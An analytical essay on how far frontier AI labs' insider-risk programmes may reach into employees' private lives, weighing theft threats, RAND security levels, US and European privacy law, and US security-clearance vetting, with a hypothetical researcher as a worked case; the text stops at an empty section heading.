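# How far frontier AI labs may reach into employees' private lives for security

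## What the labs are protecting, and the steps from work systems to private life

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Foreign intelligence services and commercial rivals want what these companies know, and getting it through an employee with legitimate access can be easier than breaking into a server. The labs therefore run programmes against insider risk, the danger that someone with authorised access does harm, on purpose or not. Governments and the defence industry have long run such programmes, but it is unsettled how far a private company may extend one into its employees' phones, bank accounts, travel and marriages.

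The labs are rapidly hiring staff to address insider risk. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that the recruitment-data firm Revelio Labs counted 33 insider-risk openings at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024, and 22 at OpenAI, up from 9. Some recruits come from US intelligence, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). Huxiu also reports that security officers recommend social and financial background checks, and even lie-detector tests. The recommendations and job counts don't establish whether the labs use these measures or how far the new investigators look into employees' lives.

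### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. RAND (2024), a US non-profit research organisation, explained their appeal to thieves by comparing the costs of training and running a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief pays only the running cost. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a cross-industry task force on lab security, pointed out that a thief can also remove the safety training that the lab added before release.

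A lab's one advantage in protecting model weights is their size, since frontier models run to terabytes. It can keep every copy on a few servers, forbid even authorised staff to read the files directly, and limit how much data leaves those servers. RAND suggests a limit below 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. All these measures apply to the company's own equipment.

Algorithmic insights are harder to hold. They are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report, point out that some of the most valuable fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Participants in their workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Between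 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen insight can be worth a great deal, and unlike a stolen model it carries over to the thief's next one. (Only a thief with chips, data and engineers can use it, though a poorer one could sell it.)

A cap on data transfers can't protect secrets that researchers remember. Much of the argument for looking into employees' private lives depends on this difference between remembered secrets and model weights. If weights were the only secret, a lab could lock down its servers and leave people mostly alone.

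### Why staff are a way in

Money is the most obvious way to recruit an insider. Robert Hanssen, the most damaging spy in the FBI's history, said he spied purely for the money. Recruiters can also appeal to an insider's beliefs. Cuba recruited Ana Montes, who spied inside US intelligence for well over a decade, through her opposition to US policy in Central America. RAND, which gives both cases, stresses that the recruiter need not admit to working for a foreign state. A recruiter might pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who finds the lab too secretive, or offer a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is moving too fast.

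Coercion often starts with a recruiter persuading an employee to copy one harmless-looking file. The recruiter then tells the employee that this was a serious offence and threatens to report it unless they copy more. Recruiters can also threaten an employee's relatives. RAND cites the accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. Thiergart said that a very high proportion of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and many of them presumably have family within reach of another government.

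RAND asked experts how likely bribery and extortion are to bring an attacker closer to the weights of an average technology company with basic defences. For both methods, the estimate was 60 to 80 per cent for the most capable criminal groups and for ordinary operations by leading state agencies, and above 80 per cent for the priority operations of the strongest states. These figures are a rough centre of expert opinion. Nobody has checked them against a count of real cases, which would be hard because most such operations never become public.

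Employees can also cause harm without meaning to. The US government's definition of insider risk, quoted in Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk*, covers people who do damage "wittingly or unwittingly". Attackers got into the password-manager company LastPass through media software on an employee's personal computer, using a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe elicitation, in which a friendly stranger at a conference steers a technical conversation and the researcher gives information away without noticing. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic had two accidental leaks in March 2026. A misconfigured content system leaked news of an unreleased model, and later that month the company exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code.

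Each of these routes gives a security team a reason to look at a different part of an employee's life. Debts or sudden wealth might point to a bribe, relatives abroad or a hidden affair to a risk of blackmail, opinions and friendships to commitment to a cause, and an old home computer to carelessness. This argument for looking into private lives has some force, but it also has obvious gaps. Such checks would not have helped with a misconfigured content system. Plenty of loyal people have debts, foreign relatives or doubts about their employer. A recruiter might exploit an employee's wish for more openness or slower development, but the same wish leads some staff to report safety problems. Martin and Mercer (2025), who come to the subject from personnel security, concede in *I'm Sorry Dave* that after decades of effort the risks from human insiders are still hard to understand and manage.

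### Five security levels

RAND grades a lab's defences by the attacker they would probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs. SL2 stops most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or pick targets by chance. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state agencies. SL5 could plausibly stop the few operations that the most capable states care about most. RAND pictures such an operation as 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. Each level includes the measures of the levels before it. The measures are benchmarks and have no legal force. In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5. Thiergart, whose task force wants to make SL5 available to US labs, estimated in May 2025 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3.

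Serious vetting of staff begins at SL3, which includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests and, for staff with direct access, some monitoring modelled on the US reliability programme for people who handle nuclear weapons.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, because insights are found where the weights never need to be: in laptops, chat logs, notebooks, conference drafts, and researchers' own devices and memories. They list 44 methods of attack, six of them new and specific to insights, and the twenty experts they consulted ranked the recruitment and manipulation of people highest. For that reason, ISL3 bans personal devices from AI research, and ISL4 requires staff to get approval for travel, disclose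 relationships, have what they publish and post reviewed, and work remotely only from approved fixed locations. ISL5 might also require staff to live on or beside the site.

The scale describes what a lab would probably need to keep a particular secret from a particular attacker, but the lab decides whether it wants that protection. The experts mostly agreed that the upper levels would be useful but would have serious drawbacks. They disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Twenty people's judgement is weak evidence for settling that question, particularly as they were mainly considering harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture.

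### The ladder of reach

Reach means how far an employer's collection of information extends from its own systems into an employee's private life. It has seven steps, and at each one the employer also collects information about someone other than the employee.

1. Company systems and premises. Software learns how each account normally behaves and alerts the security team when, for instance, someone starts opening another project's files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place this at ISL3. The lab also sees colleagues, and anyone outside who writes to a work address.

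2. Work done on personal devices. A lab that lets staff read work email on their own phones can require management software, which enforces encryption and a screen lock and can wipe the phone from a distance. A partner or child who shares the device comes under the same control.

3. Public and commercial records about the person. Before hiring, the lab buys a background check, which may cover court files, credit history and public posts. Such records also name spouses, former partners and people at the same address.

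4. Facts the employee must report, such as travel, foreign contacts and debts. At ISL4, staff with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose every relationship that could create a conflict or an opening for coercion. A new boyfriend or a cousin abroad then has an entry in a company's security file, without having agreed to it and perhaps without knowing.

5. The contents of private devices and accounts. During a leak investigation, the lab asks an employee to hand over a personal phone so that an examiner can copy it. The copy includes messages from everyone who has written to that phone, which may mean a doctor, a lawyer or a journalist.

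6. The home and physical surveillance. The onsite living quarters of ISL5 belong here, since one of their stated purposes is "more continuous oversight". So would a camera pointed at a home desk. Both take in the household and its guests.

7. Family and friends. The lab investigates them in their own right, for example by looking up a partner's employer, debts and foreign ties once the employee has reported the relationship. These people have no contract with the lab and draw no salary from it. Neither of the two RAND benchmarks lists such a check.

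The rungs are ordered by distance from the company's own systems, which is only a rough guide to how much an intrusion harms employees. Recording every keystroke on a work laptop (rung 1) can reveal more than a credit check (rung 3). It also matters whether a lab watches only the few dozen people who can access the model weights or every employee.

Better security does not always require reaching further into employees' private lives. ISL3's ban on personal devices is stricter than ISL2's phone software, but it removes the lab's reason to be on the employee's phone at all. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, describes a rule that requires two or more administrators to cooperate on any security-critical operation. That rule makes bribing one person much less useful, without the lab learning anything about anyone's private life. Researchers also recommended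 tighter access control after the alleged bugging of an OpenAI conference room, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

Some proposals are hard to place. The "insider-risk surveillance" of ISL4 combines building-entry logs, trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and the content and metadata of communications. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not specify whose accounts the communications come from. The measure stays mostly on rungs 1 and 4 if they mean only work accounts, but it is on rung 5 if they also mean private ones. A lab could adopt the same wording as its policy with either meaning.

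### What the watching is for

Security monitoring is meant to detect theft, leaks and hijacked accounts, while productivity monitoring measures how much people work and how well. Both can use the same data. For example, a door log that shows who entered the server room at 3 a.m. also shows who leaves at 4 p.m. Employees who accept security monitoring have not agreed to productivity monitoring, so a lab that quietly starts using security data to measure productivity changes the terms they accepted, even if it collects nothing new.

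Training AI models on prompts, documents and application use now gives companies another reason to record their staff. After a data exposure at Meta, teiss' *What Meta's AI training pause reveals about the next insider threat* concluded that such collections become a liability if access controls fail. The same holds for security files, probably more so. Attackers based in China used a subcontractor's stolen password to breach the US Office of Personnel Management, affecting tens of millions of security clearance questionnaires. A lab's file on its researchers' debts, affairs and relatives abroad would show a foreign intelligence service whom to approach and how.

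Protecting staff against attack differs from monitoring them. At SL5, RAND wants senior officials and people who handle sensitive material to have counterintelligence support and, where necessary, bodyguards, to make them harder to threaten or extort. Protection and monitoring can overlap, as in ISL5's onsite living quarters, which are meant for both protection and oversight. One practical way to tell them apart is by who receives the results. When a lab offers to check an employee's phone for spyware, the check is protection if the lab tells only the employee what it found, but monitoring if the findings go to investigators, whatever the lab calls it.

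This leaves open how far a lab may reach from work systems into private life, for which employees and on what grounds, before the harm to them and the people around them outweighs the theft the lab might prevent.

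## What makes an intrusion legitimate: law, consent, necessity and proportionality

A lab can stay within the law and still have no good reason to look into an employee's private life. Much of the relevant law is unsettled, so a company's lawyers may clear a practice simply because no court has ruled on it. Legitimacy takes more than legality, and it has five parts:

- A legal basis, meaning a rule or recognised interest that allows the lab to collect this information.
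- Real consent. The employee knew what they were agreeing to and could have refused without serious loss.
- Necessity. No less intrusive measure would do the job about as well.
- Proportionality. The gain in security is worth the harm to the employee and to everyone else whose information the lab picks up.
- Someone to appeal to, outside the security team, with the power to stop the intrusion or undo its effects.

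A lab can sometimes act without consent, for example when it logs who enters the server room, provided the other four parts are in place. Consent can't make up for their absence, because people may agree to checks that serve no purpose. Necessity and proportionality are easy to confuse. If only a microphone in every researcher's kitchen could stop a certain leak, the microphones would be necessary but still out of proportion to almost any secret.

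### What binds a private employer in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but it restrains only the government. Police generally need a warrant to read someone's messages, whereas a private company does not violate the federal Constitution by reading them. Searches that the government requires a company to carry out are a partial exception, which matters for work that requires a security clearance. Employees of a private lab otherwise rely on statutes, tort law (which lets people sue for civil wrongs) and, in some states, the state constitution.

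California's Labor Code forbids employers to demand or require a lie-detector test from applicants or employees. Huxiu reports that some security officers recommend such tests, but a San Francisco lab could not make them a condition of employment.

The main protection against most other intrusions is a tort called intrusion upon seclusion. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977), a summary of US judge-made law, gives the usual definition. Anyone who intentionally intrudes on another person's solitude or private affairs is liable if a reasonable person would find the intrusion highly offensive, even if the intruder never publishes or uses what they found. Examples include entering a home over the owner's objection, tapping a telephone, opening personal mail and examining a private bank account. The tort covers much of rungs 5 and 6 on the ladder of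 reach, but it gives little protection against a purchased file of court records, since those were never secluded.

Employment weakens the protection against intrusion. In a draft of the *Restatement Third, Employment Law*, the test is whether a reasonable person would find the conduct highly offensive in the employment context. The draft deals separately with employees who have agreed to the conduct. Employers can try to interpret such an agreement very broadly. Employer-Employee Law's *Section 17 Caselaw Concerning Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2008), part of a legal handbook, describes a 1993 Ohio case in which a prison supervisor hid in the ceiling of a staff restroom for over seven hours to spy on an employee. The employer argued that she had consented because she had signed a form agreeing to searches.

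### *Hill v. NCAA*

California gives its residents stronger privacy protection, which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered there. In 1972 the state's voters added privacy to the inalienable rights in its constitution. In *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Assn* (1994), the Supreme Court of California held that this right binds private organisations as well as the government. The judges relied on the argument in the voters' pamphlet against "government and business interests" stockpiling unnecessary information.

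The case concerned college athletes. The NCAA, which regulates US college sport, required them to consent to random drug tests, during which an official stood five to seven feet away and watched them urinate. Athletes at Stanford sued and won in two lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed the result and set out what a person must prove:

1. A legally protected privacy interest. This can be an interest in keeping sensitive information confidential, or in making intimate decisions and carrying on personal activities without interference or observation.
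2. A reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances. Advance notice, custom and a chance to refuse all lower it. The court cited a Philadelphia case in which applicants to a special police unit had to disclose medical and financial information, partly because people in such posts always had.
3. A serious invasion, grave enough to be an egregious breach of social norms.

If the person proves all three, the organisation can argue that the intrusion serves a legitimate competing interest. The person can then respond that a feasible and effective alternative would have intruded less.

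The burden of proof made the difference in *Hill*. The court refused to make a private organisation show that it had chosen the least intrusive method. It called the watched urination the closest question in the case, but the athletes lost on it because they had not produced substantial evidence of a workable alternative. The NCAA also didn't have to prove scientifically that the banned drugs improve performance, or show that the problem was large. About 1 per cent of the athletes tested in the first two years lost their eligibility. A lab that faced a similar suit might well win without showing that its monitoring had ever caught anyone. This standard is much weaker than necessity as defined above, which puts the burden of proof on whoever intrudes.

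Critics think the court misread the 1972 vote. SCOCAblog's *California's constitutional privacy guarantee needs a reset* argues that voters wanted a high bar for anyone invading privacy and that *Hill* set a low one. The pamphlet supports this reading, since it said the right "should be abridged only when there is compelling public need".

The Supreme Court of California left open how its test applies to drug testing by employers, observing that workplaces are very different from college sport. In a separate opinion, Justice Joyce Kennard wrote that an employer could not defeat its employees' expectation of privacy by announcing that it would strip-search them periodically, because the norms that count are those of society as a whole, not those of a company or industry. The majority did treat notice and custom as lowering expectations of privacy, so it remains unclear how much a lab gains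 by putting a monitoring policy in its staff handbook.

### *Bărbulescu* and consent in Europe

European law applies to labs too, since several have European offices and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The leading case on monitoring at work is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), from the European Court of Human Rights. Bărbulescu's employer, a private company, had told him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers, and it banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for nine days, confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée, and dismissed him.

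By eleven votes to six, the court's Grand Chamber found a violation of his right to respect for private life and correspondence. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, so the violation was Romania's: its courts had upheld the dismissal without properly weighing his privacy. National courts, the judges said, should consider these factors:

1. Whether the employer gave clear notice of the monitoring before it began.
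2. How far the monitoring went: whether the employer recorded only the flow of messages or also their content, whether it took all of them, for how long, and how many people saw the results.
3. Whether the employer had legitimate reasons. Reading content needs a weightier reason than recording flow.
4. Whether a less intrusive method would have achieved the aim.
5. What the monitoring did to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for the purpose it had declared.
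6. Whether there were safeguards, above all against reading content without advance notice.

An employee must also be able to take the matter to a court.

Bărbulescu knew about the ban on personal use, but nobody had told him that the company might read what he wrote. A Romanian court had mentioned the need to prevent disclosure of trade secrets. The Strasbourg judges called that reason theoretical, because nobody had suggested that he had exposed the company to that risk. A frontier lab could point to a more concrete threat than an ordinary company could, but a general fear of theft would still be a poor reason to read a particular employee's messages. Bărbulescu's account was also opened for work. Reading messages on a private phone is more intrusive, so the argument against it is stronger.

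The case was less effective as a remedy. It ended ten years after Bărbulescu's dismissal, and the court awarded him €1,365 for costs and no damages.

The *Bărbulescu* factors leave out consent, and employers shouldn't rely on it because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) recognises consent only if the person gives it freely. The European Data Protection Board (2020), in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679*, considers this unlikely at work, because an employee who refuses will fear the consequences. The Board allows exceptions when refusal has no adverse consequences, such as when a film crew wants to shoot in an office and the employer gives anyone who objects an equivalent desk elsewhere. It adds that consent does not justify collecting data that the stated purpose doesn't require.

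WP29, the group of national regulators that the Board replaced, had likewise written that employees are "seldom" able to give, refuse or withdraw consent freely. According to JD Supra, Greece's regulator went further, concluding that consent at work cannot count as free at all and that an employer who has relied on it cannot switch to another legal basis afterwards. The regulator also fined the accounting firm PwC over its handling of employee data, as Birketts' *Greek data protection authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data* reports. A lab in Europe would therefore normally rely on its legitimate interests, which means arguing that the processing is necessary and proportionate and that the employee's interests do not override the lab's.

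### The argument for reaching deep

Put as strongly as possible, the argument for following employees home runs like this:

1. Theft of a frontier model, or of the methods behind it, could be catastrophic.
2. Insiders can carry out such a theft or help someone else to.
3. Watching their private lives would lower the risk.
4. Staff accept the watching when they take a very well-paid job.
5. So a lab may watch its staff's private lives as closely as security requires.

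Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if no gentler measure would lower the risk as much and the reduction is worth the harm, including the harm to people who never took the job. Some of the premises are much stronger than others, so they are worth examining one at a time.

The argument that theft could be catastrophic is hard to dismiss. A lab cannot recall stolen weights, and the theft could harm the public as well as shareholders, so the lab has a stronger interest in preventing it than in protecting ordinary trade secrets. In *Hill* the judges noted that other courts had upheld drug tests for prison guards, train operators and customs inspectors, because drug use in those jobs creates extraordinary risks. The same reasoning arguably applies to employees who can copy a dangerous model.

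But a large potential loss does not by itself justify an intrusion, because the case also depends on how much the intrusion reduces the risk. Suppose a theft would do $10 billion of damage. If monitoring one researcher's private life lowers the probability of theft by one in a million each year, the monitoring is worth $10,000 a year. If it lowers the probability by one in a hundred million, it is worth $100, and few people would hand over their phone for that. The reduction in risk is far harder to estimate than the damage, and almost any intrusion looks worthwhile if the assumed damage is large enough. The premise of catastrophic loss also applies only to some secrets, since leaking a product's name, for example, would embarrass a lab but not cause a catastrophe.

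Labs acknowledge that insiders are a threat. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in its stock-market filing, tells investors to expect continued attempts by people seeking jobs under false identities, and warns that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. This supports checks on people with access to something worth stealing, which includes executives but not everyone on the payroll. Huxiu reports that about 90 per cent of companies disregard the risk that someone has compromised their executives, and that security teams have no power of veto. A programme that examines junior researchers' finances but exempts executives is inconsistent with its own rationale.

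Monitoring employees' private lives would lower the risk, but whether it is necessary depends on how it compares with measures confined to work, and labs have plenty of those. According to Constantin, OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures may annoy employees, but they don't expose anyone's private life. Some OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the company's security practices before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). A lab that has left such warnings unaddressed has a weak case for needing to see employees' bank statements.

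Defenders of deep reach can fairly reply that physical controls such as turnstiles don't stop employees from leaving with secrets they remember. The main alternative to investigating staff is to tell fewer people, so protecting these secrets either slows the lab's research or reduces its staff's privacy. Under *Hill* an alternative has to be feasible and effective, and a court might accept that a rule which crippled research was neither. Others outside the company should be harder to convince. A lab that could confine its ten most valuable ideas to twenty people, but prefers to investigate a thousand, is mostly doing so for its own convenience.

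**Staff accept the intrusion by taking the job.** A senior AI researcher can bargain more freely than almost any other employee because rival labs compete for such people, and the pay can be seen as compensation for the burdens, as it is on an oil rig. The Supreme Court of California reasoned similarly that a person who can choose freely among organisations may have a weaker privacy claim against any one of them. It also did not think that the threat of exclusion from competition made the athletes' consent involuntary.

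But the court also described college sport as less than an economic necessity, and a job is usually closer to one. There are few frontier labs, so if they all adopted the same vetting rules, a researcher who objected would have to leave the field. Someone whose visa depends on the employer might have to leave the country. Staff who joined before the policy existed never accepted it, and must submit or resign. High pay doesn't solve this, because it also means they lose more by refusing. Under the European Data Protection Board's test, none of these people consents freely.

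American and European thinking about consent differs in more than legal detail. *Hill* treats the freedom to walk away as much of what makes consent real, while European regulators want people to be able to refuse and keep their jobs. The American view seems about right for a researcher with three other job offers, but the European view is closer to how jobs work for most of the people a lab employs, including office staff and contractors.

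An employee cannot consent on behalf of a spouse or a brother. In *Bărbulescu*, the transcript included the fiancée's side of the conversation, though she was not a party to the case. Two arguments justify collecting a relative's name and relationship to the employee. Such disclosures are common in ordinary life, as when a mortgage lender learns about a borrower's partner, and relatives whom a foreign service might threaten are better off if the lab knows they exist. Neither argument justifies reading what the relative wrote. A lab that wants to protect an employee's mother can offer her help and let her decide whether to accept it.

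The best general reply to objections to this kind of scrutiny is that governments already do it. People with security clearances disclose their debts, travel and foreign relatives, and if a lab's secrets are as dangerous as the state's, it seems odd for the lab to ask for less. The analogy supports careful vetting of a small, defined group who know the terms before they take the post. It gives much less support to a company that copies only the questions. The government sets the rules for clearances, rather than the contractor who employs the person, and the Constitution binds the government when it does so. A lab that copies only the questions can pry as far as the state without being bound by the same limits.

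A lab also has to provide its own appeals process. OpenAI dismissed three researchers after an investigation into leaks, Huxiu reports. In a field with so few employers, an investigator who picks the wrong person can end a career. A panel outside the security team that could see the evidence and order the lab to delete it would decide cases much faster than the ten years Bărbulescu waited. The panel would still answer to the same chief executive, which is a reason to include at least one person from outside the lab.

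### The same researcher, with and without the weights

Leila is a hypothetical researcher at a lab in California. She has large debts and a brother in a country whose intelligence service targets AI companies. In one version of her career, she builds tests for image generation and has no access to the model weights or any closely held research. In the other, she is one of forty people who can copy the weights, and everything else about her is the same.

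Suppose the lab wants her to report debts, travel and foreign contacts (rung 4 of the ladder). If she has no access, she has almost nothing to sell, so the demand fails on necessity. Someone might still bribe her to let a stranger into the building, but a guard at the door deals with that better than a list of her relatives. If she has access, the lab has a definite reason to ask, and it can limit its questions to those that bear on bribery or coercion: debts she cannot pay, approaches from foreign officials, threats to her family. It can also make her consent more real by letting her decline the role with access and take an equivalent post instead, much like the desks in the film-crew example. The lab should record only that her brother exists and where he lives, because he still hasn't agreed to anything.

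Now suppose the lab wants to copy her private phone every six months (rung 5). It has no case if she lacks access to the weights, and only a slightly better one if she has it. The phone also holds other people's messages, possibly including some from a lawyer she has consulted about the lab, and server controls are a better way to catch someone copying the weights. The lab's reason is that she could be a thief, which is true of all forty and is close to the theoretical reason that failed in *Bărbulescu*. Things change if the server logs show an unexplained transfer from her account one evening. An outside examiner might then reasonably ask for that evening's records from her phone, with her lawyer present. The evidence about Leila justifies that request, and her job title adds little to it.

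Suppose Leila still has no access to the weights but knows an unpublished training method that fits into a few lines. She now has something valuable to sell, so there is again a case for asking about her debts and foreign contacts. The case for copying her phone is barely stronger, because she could explain the method to her brother over dinner.

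## What security-clearance programs check, and what they leave alone

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may have access to classified information. The US clearance system is the largest precedent for vetting the staff of AI labs. By January 2025 the government was running continuous checks on roughly four million clearance holders, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025). *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that about 948,000 of the people enrolled, roughly a quarter, work for private contractors.

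The Director of National Intelligence sets the rules through Security Executive Agent Directives (SEADs). Under these directives, the government asks about debts, romantic partners, drinking and relatives abroad, which is more than most private employers would ask about. The same rules keep routine vetting out of people's phones, private accounts and homes.

### From questionnaire to decision

People can't apply for a clearance on their own; a government agency or a contractor has to put them forward for work that needs one. The applicant then fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire on past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some kinds of mental health treatment. The applicant also signs releases that let investigators obtain records from employers, schools, credit bureaus and others. After more than 30 years with the same forms,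 the government has begun to replace them with a simpler one, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials running the reform.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes 85 per cent of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025), and carries out most of the investigations. Investigators compare the form with records. For a Top Secret clearance they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbours, colleagues and former spouses, and search government files on a spouse or live-in partner. This is a limited version of rung 7 on the ladder of reach, the investigation of family and friends.

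Between April and June 2026, DCSA took an average of 57 days to investigate people for Secret clearances and similar posts, and 82 days for Top Secret. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of people start work sooner, after a preliminary check, though only about half of agencies had sent in data.

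Officials then weigh the file against the thirteen guidelines of SEAD 4, which the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Officials have to judge the whole person, including how long ago something happened, how old the person was, why they did it, whether they have changed and whether someone could use it to coerce them. Concerns under a single guideline can still be enough for a refusal. Officials may not draw a negative inference from mental health counselling alone, or act on a polygraph examiner's reading alone.

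If Leila, the hypothetical researcher with large debts and a brother in a country that targets AI companies, applied for a clearance, officials would consider her brother under the guideline on foreign influence and her debts under the one on finances. Having a foreign brother would not disqualify her, but officials would ask whether the relationship creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation, taking into account that his country goes after American secrets. She could answer that his job makes it unlikely she would ever have to choose between him and the United States, or that her own ties to the United States are much stronger. A lab could ask the same question, because it concerns the risk the relationship creates and not where the relative was born.

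Clearance programs use a harsher standard of proof than criminal courts, which give the accused the benefit of the doubt. Officials may approve someone only if access is clearly consistent with the national interest, and "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security". That may be reasonable for a few secrets whose loss would be disastrous. If a company applied this standard to all its employees, many honest people would lose their jobs because nobody could rule out a problem.

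### Continuous checks

Until recently, the government reinvestigated clearance holders at fixed intervals. Jones reports in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* that in 2017 the intervals were ten years for Secret clearances and six for Top Secret. A holder could start taking money from a foreign intelligence service a month after passing and face no further investigation for years, unless someone reported them.

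Continuous vetting is meant to close that gap with automated, ongoing checks of records. SEAD 6, the 2018 directive on the subject, uses the older name, continuous evaluation. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) described the process in ODNI's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2018):

1. The agency responsible for the holder enters identifying details into the system, such as name, date of birth, social security number, passport information, addresses, and personal email addresses and phone numbers.
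2. Software compares these details with databases. Some belong to the government and cover law enforcement, terrorism, finance, foreign travel and current clearance status. Others are credit files and public records that commercial firms have gathered.
3. If a record matches one of the system's rules, the software sends the agency an alert.
4. Security staff at the agency check that the alert concerns the right person.
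5. If it does, they decide whether to investigate further. Officials then use whatever the investigation finds to reconsider the person's clearance.

The system uses a clearance holder's personal email address and phone number to find records about them, but it does not open the mailbox or listen to calls. It keeps those records only as long as it needs to deliver them, but it keeps the holder's identifying details so that the checks can continue. In 2021 ODNI added one-time checks of job applicants, according to the Federal Register's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2021). The system discards applicants' details after delivering the results.

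Clearance holders have little control over this data. Where it considers this necessary, ODNI has exempted the system from parts of the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on federal files about individuals. The exemptions cover the rights to see and correct one's records and the duty to keep only relevant and necessary information. ODNI also lists fifteen "routine uses" under which it may share records, including with police forces and, in some circumstances, foreign governments. A lab that copied this would fail the test of having someone to appeal to, because employees can't contest files they aren't allowed to read.

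In 2026 the government largely gave up scheduled reinvestigations. On 19 May DCSA (2026) announced that it would no longer require them for contractor staff in national security posts, who must instead submit an updated questionnaire and releases every five years, whatever their level of clearance. At the end of June DCSA stopped offering reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Agencies scheduled 7,716 of them from January to March 2025 and 73 from April to June 2026. Investigators still use them to resolve serious problems. According to Jones, the presidential order that requires periodic reinvestigation remains in force, but ODNI and the government's personnel office count enrolment in continuous vetting as compliance.

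All national security personnel are now in continuous vetting, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), which cites the council. The government has since been adding people who handle no secrets. By June 2026 it had enrolled 78 per cent of its vetted workforce, including 54 per cent of those in "public trust" jobs, where misconduct could damage confidence in the government but not national security. Low-risk staff are next, and the council wants everyone enrolled by September 2028. Checks that began with people who know secrets are becoming a condition of ordinary federal employment. A lab that starts with the forty people who can copy its model weights could easily do the same, since adding another employee to an automated system costs very little.

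Continuous vetting is less intrusive than a reinvestigation in that an investigator no longer comes every few years to question the holder's neighbours. Most quarters also produce few alerts, with about 1.13 new actionable ones for every hundred people enrolled, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. But the checks never stop, and the holder doesn't know when one has found something.

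### What holders must report

Databases don't record a love affair or a friendly approach at a conference, so the government also requires clearance holders to report on themselves. The rules are in SEAD 3, which took effect in June 2017. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* summarises them for staff.

Before a private trip abroad, a clearance holder must submit an itinerary and get approval, then report any change to it within five working days of returning. Holders only have to report an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico afterwards. They must report any contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, obligation or intimacy, and any contact with a foreign national that involves exchanging personal information, even if they met online. After the first report,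 they need to update the agency only if the relationship changes significantly.

Other duties depend on the level of access:

- With Secret access, holders report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, treatment for alcohol or drug problems, and applications for foreign citizenship or use of a foreign passport. They also report attempts to blackmail them or draw secrets out of them, and approaches from journalists who want protected information.
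- With Top Secret access, holders also report foreign bank accounts, property and business interests, voting in a foreign election, adopting a child who is not a US citizen, financial anomalies, marriage, anyone they live with, and foreign roommates.

Clearance holders must also report certain things about each other, including unexplained wealth, heavy debts, alcohol abuse, and signs of mental health problems that might affect someone's ability to protect secrets. ODNI defends this duty by saying that after several espionage cases, colleagues recalled noticing odd behaviour but had not known how to report it or to whom. That supports giving staff somewhere to raise concerns, but it is weaker support for requiring them to report a colleague's drinking, which might discourage the colleague from asking for help.

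Rung 4 of the ladder is thus well established in government. In return for the information, the state briefs travellers on security before they leave and can help clearance holders who report an approach. It also adjusts the questions to the level of access, as a lab could.

### Where the checks stop

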